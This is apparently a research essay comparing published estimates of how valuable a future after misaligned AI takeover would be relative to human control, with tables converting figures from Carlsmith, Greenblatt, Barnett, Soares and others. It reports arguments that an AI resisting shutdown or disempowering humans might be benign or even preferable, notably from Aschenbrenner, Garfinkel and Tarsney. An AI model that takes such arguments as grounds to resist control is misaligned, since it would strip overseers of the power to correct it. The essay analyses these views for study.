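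Reviewers disagreed far more about whether the catastrophe would happen. One of the three who gave 98 percent put the overall risk by 2070 at about one in five million, while Kokotajlo put it at 65 percent. Disagreement about the sixth premise can't account for a gap that large, since replacing Carlsmith's 95 percent with Aschenbrenner's 50 percent lowers the product of Carlsmith's six probabilities only from about 5 percent to just under 3 percent.

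Aschenbrenner (2021) explained his 50 percent estimate in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He thought people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and probably win, so an AI that ended up in charge would more likely be one that people hadn't bothered to stop. His example was an AI that maximizes gross domestic product, properly understood. It might neglect opera, but he thought present society does something similar, and that the AI might do better because it would be more likely to settle space. He compared the typical result to a disfavored political party taking power.

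He also thought an AI might have better values than ours. Evolution is crude, yet it produced a sophisticated morality in humans, and he thought a smarter AI was more likely to know what is right. Since he couldn't distinguish the AI's situation from ours, he halved the probability of catastrophe as a starting point.

Carlsmith replied that in most cases where all five earlier premises hold, people would have wanted to stop the AI and been unable to. He also expected that pushing GDP to its limit would break its connection with human welfare, and he doubted that training an AI to get clicks on a website would give it anything like human morality. He thought that someone who couldn't say whether maximizing clicks was a worse aim than their own would be close to general skepticism about morality. He granted that enough pessimism about humanity's own prospects makes losing control less bad.

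Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt draw opposite conclusions about an AI's values from the fact that it has taken power. Greenblatt thinks AIs with bad values are more likely to try, while Aschenbrenner thinks they are more likely to be stopped. Both could be right. Suppose 10 of 100 AIs with mildly flawed values and 90 of 100 with terrible values try to take power. If people stop 4 of the 10 and 81 of the 90, then 6 mildly flawed AIs and 9 terrible ones succeed, so 40 percent of the AIs in power have mildly flawed values. That figure would be 10 percent if we ignored people's resistance, and about 86 percent if we ignored the difference in how many try.

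Aschenbrenner's 50 percent also doesn't quite answer Carlsmith's question, because Aschenbrenner mostly left out the mild cases when he estimated the chance of disempowerment. He said he would have given the sixth premise a lower figure if he had counted them.

Garfinkel, who gave 75 percent in his own answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, largely agreed with Carlsmith's discussion but added three considerations. If AIs keep competing with each other, the most competitive kinds will spread whether or not anyone solves alignment, so aligned and unaligned futures might end up similar. An AI could also resist being shut down and still care about welfare and inequality, like a good dictator who refuses to give up power. If human values tend to get worse over time, Garfinkel thought the present generation might even be better off creating such an AI by accident.

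He also argues that people may never give up power willingly, even if they should. They might enslave AIs, keep their numbers far below the ideal, or create AIs that suffer. Losing power by accident could then be better than keeping it. Tarsney, who gave 80 percent, similarly thought it plausible that humans ought to have empowered the AIs in these scenarios.

Garfinkel also found "disempowerment" hard to define. He asked whether it would cover the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith was inclined to count faithful copies of people as human. He also said that the good dictator wouldn't count as disempowerment if people could still direct huge amounts of resources as they liked. This excludes one of the better AI futures from the premise, which makes a high probability easier to defend.

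### What superforecasters said

Good Judgment, a company that organizes forecasts, put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually strong forecasting records. Open Philanthropy funded this too. Their individual forecasts for the sixth premise had a median of 76.5 percent. The median was 20 percent among the ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts and 95 percent among the eleven non-experts.

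After discussion, the median fell to 40 percent in May 2023. Other superforecasters had joined by then, so the fall doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

Some respondents who gave low answers seem to have answered a different question. One AI expert put the sixth premise at 10 percent and the overall chance of catastrophe at 15 percent. If the overall figure covers only cases in which all six premises hold, as it did for the earlier reviewers, it can't be higher than the figure for any one premise. This expert may have estimated how likely a catastrophe is, rather than how likely disempowerment is to be catastrophic. Another expert gave the sixth premise 6 percent and the overall risk 5 percent, although that person's six figures multiply to less than 0.01 percent.

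In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) said the results had made him a little more skeptical of his own estimates. He was especially reluctant to defer on the sixth premise because he regards it as largely a question of ethics. A good record of predicting elections or wars is little evidence of good judgment about whether a future full of strange minds would be worthwhile, though it might help with guessing what those minds would be like.

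### Why these probabilities are not fractions

Carlsmith was 95 percent confident that the loss of value would be drastic, but he didn't say how large a loss counts as drastic. His figure doesn't mean that an AI future would keep 5 percent of the value of a human one.

Suppose a catastrophe means losing at least half of the future's value. Hana is certain that an AI future would keep 30 percent of the value, so she puts the probability of catastrophe at 100 percent. Ivo thinks there is a 90 percent chance that an AI future would be worthless and a 10 percent chance that it would be as good as human control. He puts the probability of catastrophe at 90 percent and expects the AI future to keep 10 percent of the value on average. Hana is more confident of a catastrophe than Ivo, yet she values the AI future three times as much.

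The table below shows which retained fractions are consistent with a given answer, assuming that no AI future is worse than nothing or better than a future under human control.

| Probability of catastrophe | If drastic means losing at least 50% | If drastic means losing at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (Carlsmith) | 2.5% to 52.5% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| 50% (Aschenbrenner) | 25% to 75% | 5% to 55% |
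| 40% (superforecasters in May 2023) | 30% to 80% | 6% to 64% |

Greenblatt's estimate of 10 to 30 percent fits easily with Carlsmith's 95 percent probability under the looser definition, but only the low end of Greenblatt's range fits under the stricter one. Subtracting Carlsmith's probability from 100 percent gives the fraction of value retained only if every AI future is worth either nothing or as much as human control. That assumption is close to the Dichotomy that Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against.

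Ord defines the catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which adds a further ambiguity that Carlsmith discusses but does not resolve. If potential means the best future still open, an AI takeover might not destroy it, since the AIs could still choose to create a wonderful future. If potential means the expected value of the future, even learning that the universe is smaller than people thought could be an existential catastrophe.

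Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI estimates only the chance of catastrophe, so it leaves open how good a future without one would be. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland criticizes the report for focusing on avoiding catastrophe rather than reaching a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks this framing may bias people toward low estimates of risk.

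### The 2026 survey

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, surveyed attendees about risk and priorities. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25 percent. The mean was 34 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

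Respondents also said whether people working on existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by humans using AI averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Work on better futures, the cause MacAskill argues for, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, a slight lean toward less work that came almost entirely from people who expected AI that could automate most jobs to take longer to develop. Those who gave even odds of such AI by 2032 leaned toward more work.

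Respondents may have favored work on human takeover because few people do it, which is also Davidson's reason, and one said that their answers mainly reflected neglect. The scores therefore don't necessarily show that the field now shares Davidson's view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. The question was also ambiguous. A critic guessed that some people wanted more of everything, while others imagined a fixed budget where any increase required a cut elsewhere.

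Several respondents explained that they didn't equate disempowerment with a worthless future. One put extinction below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment was significantly likely, but added that this "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad." Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if what humans would want after reflection still strongly influenced it, even if present-day humans were gone. A third reserved the word for futures that preserve few or none of our values, and excluded those in which people deliberately empower a successor species. The 25 percent median therefore combines estimates of different events, only some of which are bad by definition.

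The critic also objected to the sample, arguing that the organizers had chosen attendees partly for sharing one cluster of views, given them a reading list that included prominent memos on human takeover, and then reported their answers as the beliefs of "leaders and key thinkers". The critic guessed that this cluster represents about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organizer replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had determined which memos became prominent.

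Another commenter named groups that might be missing, including MIRI, the Pause AI movement and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought that roughly half of those groups were decently represented. People who doubt that AI threatens human survival were unlikely to attend, and some who did attend may have kept their answers private. The survey is reasonable evidence about one influential community but poor evidence about experts in general.

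The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project that spent eight weeks examining why 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither this project nor the survey asked how good a future under misaligned AI would be compared with one under human control.

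No published survey appears to have asked a group of people for a retained fraction. A survey could do this by putting Moorhouse and MacAskill's gamble to each respondent. It would also need to specify whether "AI takeover" includes the mild cases that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

### Figures that look like estimates of value

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive in expectation, and that it would have a 25 percent chance of causing extinction. These guesses are separate from his guesses about value, and they don't imply that the future would keep 50 or 75 percent of its value.

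He arrives at these estimates by considering three causes of death. The largest is industrial expansion, in which AIs destroy the conditions humans need to live while building factories and power plants. He thinks even a slight wish to keep people alive would usually prevent this, because sparing them would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. He still gives extinction from this cause a 15 percent chance, because the AIs might lack even that wish or fail to act on it. He adds about 4 percent for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to killing them. The takeover itself might also kill people, because killing helps the AIs win or keep power, and he gives extinction from this a 5 percent chance if expansion hasn't already caused it. Together these come to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects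 about 35 percent of people to die, which adds about 25 percentage points to the expected death toll and brings it to around half of all people.

Greenblatt thinks that moderate disagreements over these numbers shouldn't change what people do, since the future would probably be much less good even if humans survived. One of his readers described an AI that would spare everyone but give them almost nothing. It would count each human death as a loss of 1 point, a star used as humans would like as a gain of 10, and a star used for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would slow its expansion to avoid that, but it would keep every star that people didn't need for survival. The reader thought there was only a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even this much.

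The share of galaxies that humans keep isn't a retained fraction either, because it leaves out what the AIs do with the rest. If humans keep a share *s* and value grows in proportion to resources, the future's value compared with full human control is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × (value of a galaxy under AI ÷ value of a galaxy under humans).

Suppose humans keep 20 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, or a thousandth. If the AIs' galaxies are worthless, the future has 0.1 percent of the value it would have if humans kept them all. If each is worth 20 percent as much as a human one, the figure is about 20.1 percent, nearly all of it from the AIs' galaxies. For someone who thinks value levels off early, 20 million galaxies might be enough for almost everything that matters.

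A claim that nearly all of the future's value depends on what AIs do describes how much is at stake in their behavior, not how much value would remain if they were misaligned. It could be just as true of a future that humans control. If AIs do 99 percent of the valuable work in a human-controlled future, and misaligned AIs would create 15 percent as much value in total, the retained fraction is 15 percent.

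## The estimates on one scale

Most people who have estimated the value of an unaligned-AI future give it as a share of the value of a better future. Others only rank the futures. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, gives a probability for a ranking, putting 52 percent on the claim that human-controlled advanced AI would in expectation lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding cites this figure to challenge the common assumption that a human-controlled future would obviously be far better.

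A blank cell means the author did not say. The table leaves out numbers invented for illustration, such as Shah's one in a thousand.

| Author and date | Figure or rank | Benchmark | Zero point | Condition on the AI | Moral view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | 25%, possibly 0% to over 90% | Aligned AI | | Unaligned, with goals worth achieving | |
| Christiano, 2018 | At least 90%, by definition | Aligned AI | Extinction | A "good successor" | |
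| Reader of Christiano | Slightly worse, perhaps 99% | Our distant descendants | Extinction | Paperclip maximizer | |
| Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018 | Perhaps worse | Settlement by humans or their descendants | | Uncontrolled AI, among other successors | |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 95% chance of catastrophe | Humanity's potential | | AIs that disempower nearly everyone | |
| Carlsmith's reviewers, 2021 or later | 50% to 98% chance of catastrophe, with one far lower | Humanity's potential | | Same | |
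| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 40% chance of catastrophe | Humanity's potential | | Same | |
| DiGiovanni, 2021 | Slightly less suffering | Human settlement | | Unaligned | Amount of suffering |
| Soares, 2022 | 90% Unconscious Meh, 10% Conscious Meh | Best achievable future | Empty space | Misaligned superintelligence | Cosmopolitan value |
| Reader of Soares | 60% Unconscious Meh, 10% Conscious Meh, 30% Weak Dystopia | Best achievable future | Empty space | Misaligned superintelligence | |
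| Greenblatt, December 2023 | 10% to 30% | Human control | | AIs that take over | His own values |
| Barnett, December 2023 | 15% if built now, 25% if built in 100 years | Aligned AI built now | | Unaligned, with or without a coup | Extra weight on people alive now |
| Greenblatt to Neyman, 2024 | 1/9 | His own control | | AIs that gain most power | His idealized values, without trade |
| Greenblatt to Neyman, 2024 | Probably somewhat worse | No spacefaring civilization from Earth | | AIs that gain most power | His own values |
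| Reader of Neyman, 2024 | Close to zero | | | Unaligned | |
| Commenter, probably Wei Dai, 2024 | Below zero | | | Misaligned AI controlling the universe | Some weight on suffering-focused ethics |
| Barnett, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, 2024 | No clear difference | Aligned AI | | AIs that companies would build anyway | Total utilitarianism |
| Greenblatt to Barnett, 2024 | 1% to 5% | A future that follows his idealized values | | Unaligned | His idealized values |
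| Davidson, for Forethought, 2025 | Leans towards less bad | Takeover by a person or small group | | AIs that seize power | Human moral standards |
| LessWrong readers of the Forethought essay, 2025 | Probably worse, or about the same | Takeover by a person or small group | | AIs that seize power | |
| MacAskill, 2025 | Roughly zero | Best feasible future | Extinction | Misaligned AIs that take over | |
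| Greenblatt, 2025 | 0, by definition (human control: 10% to 20%) | The outcome he would choose after long thought | A paperclipper | A paperclipper | His idealized values |
| Neyman, 2025 or later | 0, in effect | An extremely good future | | AIs that take over | |
| Mia and Will, for Forethought, 2026 | 0, by assumption (human control in 2027: 0.21 and 0.044) | Best achievable future | AI takeover | AIs that take over | |
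| Tomasik, quoted by Vinding | 52% chance of more suffering | Human-controlled AI | | Uncontrolled | Amount of suffering |

### Converting to a share of human control

The most useful common scale is the value of an unaligned-AI future as a share of the value of a human-controlled one. If one person has valued both futures from the same zero point, dividing the first value by the second gives this share.

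Greenblatt's 1/9 is the AI future's value as a share of the value of a future he controlled himself. Dividing it by human control's share gives (1/9) ÷ (2/3), or about 17 percent, if that share is 2/3, the likelier reading of his comment, and (1/9) ÷ (1/3), or 33 percent, if it is 1/3. Neither figure includes acausal trade. If trade added 1/9 to both the AI future's share and human control's, the first figure would rise to (2/9) ÷ (7/9), or about 29 percent.

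Greenblatt's ranges in his reply to Barnett give a ratio of 20 percent (1 ÷ 5) if their pessimistic ends are paired and 25 percent (5 ÷ 20) if their optimistic ends are paired. If the two ranges varied independently, the ratio could be anywhere from 5 percent (1 ÷ 20) to 100 percent (5 ÷ 5). Pairing them is more reasonable, because someone who learned that their ideals were unusually demanding would lower both figures.

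Barnett estimates that unaligned AI built now would be worth 15 percent as much as aligned AI built now, so this figure needs no conversion. Against the same benchmark, he values unaligned AI built in a century at 25 percent and aligned AI built then at 50 percent. Unaligned AI built in a century would therefore be worth 25 ÷ 50, or half, as much as aligned AI built at the same time.

Soares expects humans with aligned superintelligence to achieve nearly everything possible, so for him a percentage of the best possible future's value is nearly the same percentage of the value of a future under human control. Turning his odds into an estimate also requires assigning a value to each outcome, and the three judges imagined earlier got 0.001, 3 and 21 percent. The probabilities of catastrophe can be converted only to ranges.

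| Estimate | As stated | Share of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 10% to 30% | 10% to 30% |
| Greenblatt to Neyman, 2024 | 11% | 17%, or 33% on the other reading |
| Greenblatt to Barnett, 2024 | 1% to 5% | 20% to 25% |
| Barnett, 2023, AI built now | 15% | 15% |
| Barnett, 2023, AI built in 100 years | 25% | 50% |
| Christiano, 2018 | 25% | 25% |
| Soares, 2022 | Odds | 0.001% to 21%, depending on the values chosen |
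| Carlsmith, 2021 | 95% chance of catastrophe | 2.5% to 52.5% |
| Aschenbrenner, 2021 | 50% chance of catastrophe | 25% to 75% |

These conversions assume that a universe nobody uses is worth nothing, although only Soares stated that zero point. For the last two rows, they also assume that a catastrophe means losing at least half of the future's value, and that no AI future is worth less than nothing or more than a future under human control.

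Greenblatt's estimates from 2023 and 2024 range from 1 to 30 percent as written, but they all lie between 10 and 33 percent when converted to one scale. He seems to have held one rough opinion and expressed it relative to three benchmarks.

### How the benchmark moves a figure

Suppose an unaligned future is worth 1 percent of the best feasible one. Mia's figure for human control in 2027 is 0.21, so the unaligned future would be worth 0.01 ÷ 0.21, or about 5 percent, as much as human control. Will's figure is 0.044, which gives about 23 percent. These percentages differ almost fivefold, even with the same value for the unaligned future, because Mia and Will disagree about the value of human control.

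Part of that gap exists because Forethought scores every human future short of near-best as zero. If those futures were instead worth 5 percent as much as the best, the two totals would rise to about 0.25 and 0.09, and the same AI future would be worth 4 percent as much as human control on Mia's figure and 11 percent on Will's.

Greenblatt's estimate of 10 to 30 percent of the value of human control would be 2 to 6 percent of the best feasible future on Mia's figure and 0.4 to 1.3 percent on MacAskill's. MacAskill could therefore call a takeover "roughly zero-value" on his scale without disagreeing much with Greenblatt about what the AIs would do.

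The conversion fails when the numerator and denominator reflect different people's values. Gita, one of the three judges of Soares's odds, values misaligned AI at 21 percent of the best future. Dividing that by Mia's 0.21 for human control would make an AI takeover look exactly as good as human control. But Gita values a universe of fairly happy people at more than half of the best future, while the calculation behind Mia's figure values it at zero. Gita would therefore value human control far above 0.21, so the apparent equality is an error.

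### How the zero point changes the sign

In Greenblatt's 2023 figures, the same future has positive value compared with an empty universe but negative value compared with a universe left to aliens.

At the midpoints of his ranges, human control is worth 100, alien control 70 and AI control 20. If an empty universe counts as zero, the AI future is worth 20 percent as much as the human one. Zero could instead be set at the value of a universe without a civilization from Earth. If there is a one in three chance that aliens would use the space, that universe is worth 70 ÷ 3, or about 23, and the AI future is worth (20 − 23) ÷ (100 − 23), or about −4 percent. With MacAskill's even chance of aliens, that universe is worth 35 and the AI future is worth −23 percent. The AI future's value becomes negative when the chance of aliens exceeds 20 ÷ 70, or about 29 percent.

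Greenblatt's ranges leave even the sign of the figure uncertain. With a 50 percent chance of aliens, it runs from +7 percent, if AIs are worth 30 and aliens 50, to −64 percent, if AIs are worth 10 and aliens 90. The disagreement about aliens concerns astronomy and alien psychology, so someone can change their mind about it without changing their opinion of AI.

### Average takeovers and near misses

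A reader of Davidson's Forethought essay argued that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where people only just fail to solve it with worlds where they only just succeed, and that AIs from a near miss are more likely to keep some human values. None of the figures in the table takes this into account.

For example, suppose one takeover in five follows a near miss and leads to a future worth 30 percent as much as one under human control, while the others lead to futures worth 5 percent. The average is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 percent. If a little more alignment work can prevent only the takeovers that follow near misses, each one it prevents saves 70 percent of the value of human control, not the 90 percent the average implies. The value of human control may need a similar correction, since people who barely succeeded at alignment might also use the future less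 well.

In the Forethought note, Mia takes it as stronger evidence of a competent society if society avoids a coup, a takeover and other catastrophes when AI arrives soon than if it faces the same problems more slowly. Greenblatt makes a related adjustment when he lowers his opinion of the AIs because they took over. Both corrections are sensible, and both widen the gap between AI and human control.

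### Disagreements that remain after conversion

Soares expects an AI capable of takeover to have goals almost unrelated to ours. Davidson expects goals that people can recognize and mostly approve of, and Barnett expects AIs much like ordinary employees. Converting their views to a common scale doesn't resolve this disagreement. An AI's goals depend heavily on how it is trained. The Forethought note contrasts today's AIs, which learn a lot about human values from text before developers train their behavior, with hypothetical AIs that learn from scratch to win strategy games like StarCraft. If takeover-capable AIs turned out to be closer to the first kind, Soares's odds would look too pessimistic. Greenblatt has said he can imagine learning facts about AIs that would make him feel a lot better about a takeover.

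An AI's values may also change after a takeover. In the Forethought essay, Davidson points out that people a thousand years ago might have said only God was good, and that such beliefs didn't survive scientific progress. AIs' values might go through similar upheavals as they learn more. He thinks people give this possibility too much weight, because the values of humans who kept control would go through similar changes.

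People who agreed about an AI's goals could still disagree about how valuable partial overlap with human values is. Greenblatt told Neyman that small departures from his idealized values probably aren't that bad. Bensinger's comparison with a combination lock implies that small departures are usually disastrous.

**How much humans would spend on reflective altruism.** Greenblatt expects humans to spend more than half of distant resources on reflective altruism, while Barnett expects them to spend mostly on ordinary wants. Suppose that only spending on reflective altruism creates value, and that AIs would devote 5 percent of their resources to it. If humans would devote 50 percent, the AI future is worth a tenth as much as human control. If humans would devote 10 percent, it is worth half as much, and if they would devote 5 percent, the two are worth the same. Deciding whether the AI future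 is worth 10 percent or 50 percent as much therefore depends as much on predicting human spending as on predicting AI spending.

Mia and Will differ over the same thing. Multiplying their 2027 probabilities of good-enough values and of successful reflection gives 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.285 for Mia and 0.16 × 0.345 = 0.055 for Will. This fivefold gap accounts for all of the difference between their totals, because Will is slightly more optimistic about everything else.

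The ranking of human takeover similarly depends on what a dictator would do with distant galaxies. One LessWrong reader of the Forethought essay thought that even a terrible dictator would rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out pretty good and only the region near the dictator bad. Another replied that a ruler who only wanted to stay alive as long as possible would send out self-replicating probes to convert all reachable matter into stored energy. Human takeover keeps most of the value of human control if the first reader is right, in which case Davidson's ranking is probably wrong, but it might keep almost none if the second is right.

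People who expect the same futures can reach very different estimates if they disagree about how bad the worst suffering is. Suppose that using every resource in the best way would create 100 points of value. Human control would create 60 points and an AI takeover 10, but each would also devote 1 percent of resources to the worst possible suffering. If the worst use of resources is five times as bad as the best use is good, which is Greenblatt's guess, the suffering subtracts 5 points from each future. Human control is then worth 55 points and the AI future 5, or 9 percent as much. If the worst use is 50 times as bad, the suffering subtracts 50 points from each. Human control is then worth 10 points and the AI future −40, so the fraction is −400 percent.

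Someone who cares only about suffering would compare only how much of it each future contains, which is why Tomasik can be near 50–50 while most people in the table strongly prefer human control. If he thought the gap in suffering would be equally large whichever side it favored, his 52 percent would give human control an expected advantage of only 4 percent of that gap (0.52 − 0.48). Vinding thinks the comparison is difficult and that no clear consensus has emerged, and cites the literature on human moral failings as a reason for pessimism about human-controlled futures.

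### Why an average would mislead

The average of these figures depends heavily on which ones are included and how they are scaled. Seven seem usable as published: 20 percent for the middle of Greenblatt's 2023 range, 11 and 3 percent for his two from 2024, 15 and 25 percent from Barnett, 25 percent from Christiano and 0 from Forethought. Their average is 14 percent. Converting them to shares of the value of human control and dropping the zero, which was only an assumption, raises the average to 25 percent. Half of the six remaining figures are Greenblatt's. Neither average includes Soares, the commenter who expected a negative value, or anyone who gave only a ranking. Adding one estimate of −400 percent would lower the second average to about −36 percent.

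Averaging the fractions of value that an AI takeover would retain is a mistake even for one person who is unsure. Suppose Jonas thinks humans are equally likely to use the future well, making it worth 50, or badly, making it worth 2. He expects a takeover to be worth 2 in either case. The takeover would retain 4 percent of the value if humans would do well and 100 percent if they would do badly, which averages to 52 percent. But the expected value of human control is 26, so a takeover would retain less than 8 percent of it. Averaging the fractions gives too much weight to the case where there was little to lose. Jonas can fix this by averaging the values before dividing, but different people can't do the same without first agreeing on how to compare their scales.

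The estimates are also far from independent. Greenblatt gave his 2023 and 2024 figures in replies to Barnett and Neyman, and both he and Barnett drew on Christiano's essay. Kokotajlo and Soares both reviewed Carlsmith's report, and Kokotajlo also commented on a draft of Davidson's Forethought essay. Lukas Finnveden, Max Dalton and Rose Hadshar commented on both that essay and the Forethought note with Mia's and Will's figures. Greenblatt has said he partly defers to others in thinking that preventing a takeover is the best way to improve the long-term future.

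People who read and argue with each other can still reach good conclusions, and the arguments probably corrected some errors, but they can also share a mistake. The picture of unaligned AI as a paperclip maximizer, which Barnett blames for many low estimates, may be one such mistake. If he is right, low estimates from people who all started with that picture are not independent evidence that the value is low.

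If *n* equally reliable estimates have errors with a correlation of *r* between each pair, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. With ten estimates and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. Nobody has measured the correlation between the errors in these estimates, so 0.5 is only an example. The superforecasters were probably the most independent group, but they worked from Carlsmith's premises, and they estimated the probability of catastrophe, not the value of an unaligned future as a fraction of an aligned one.
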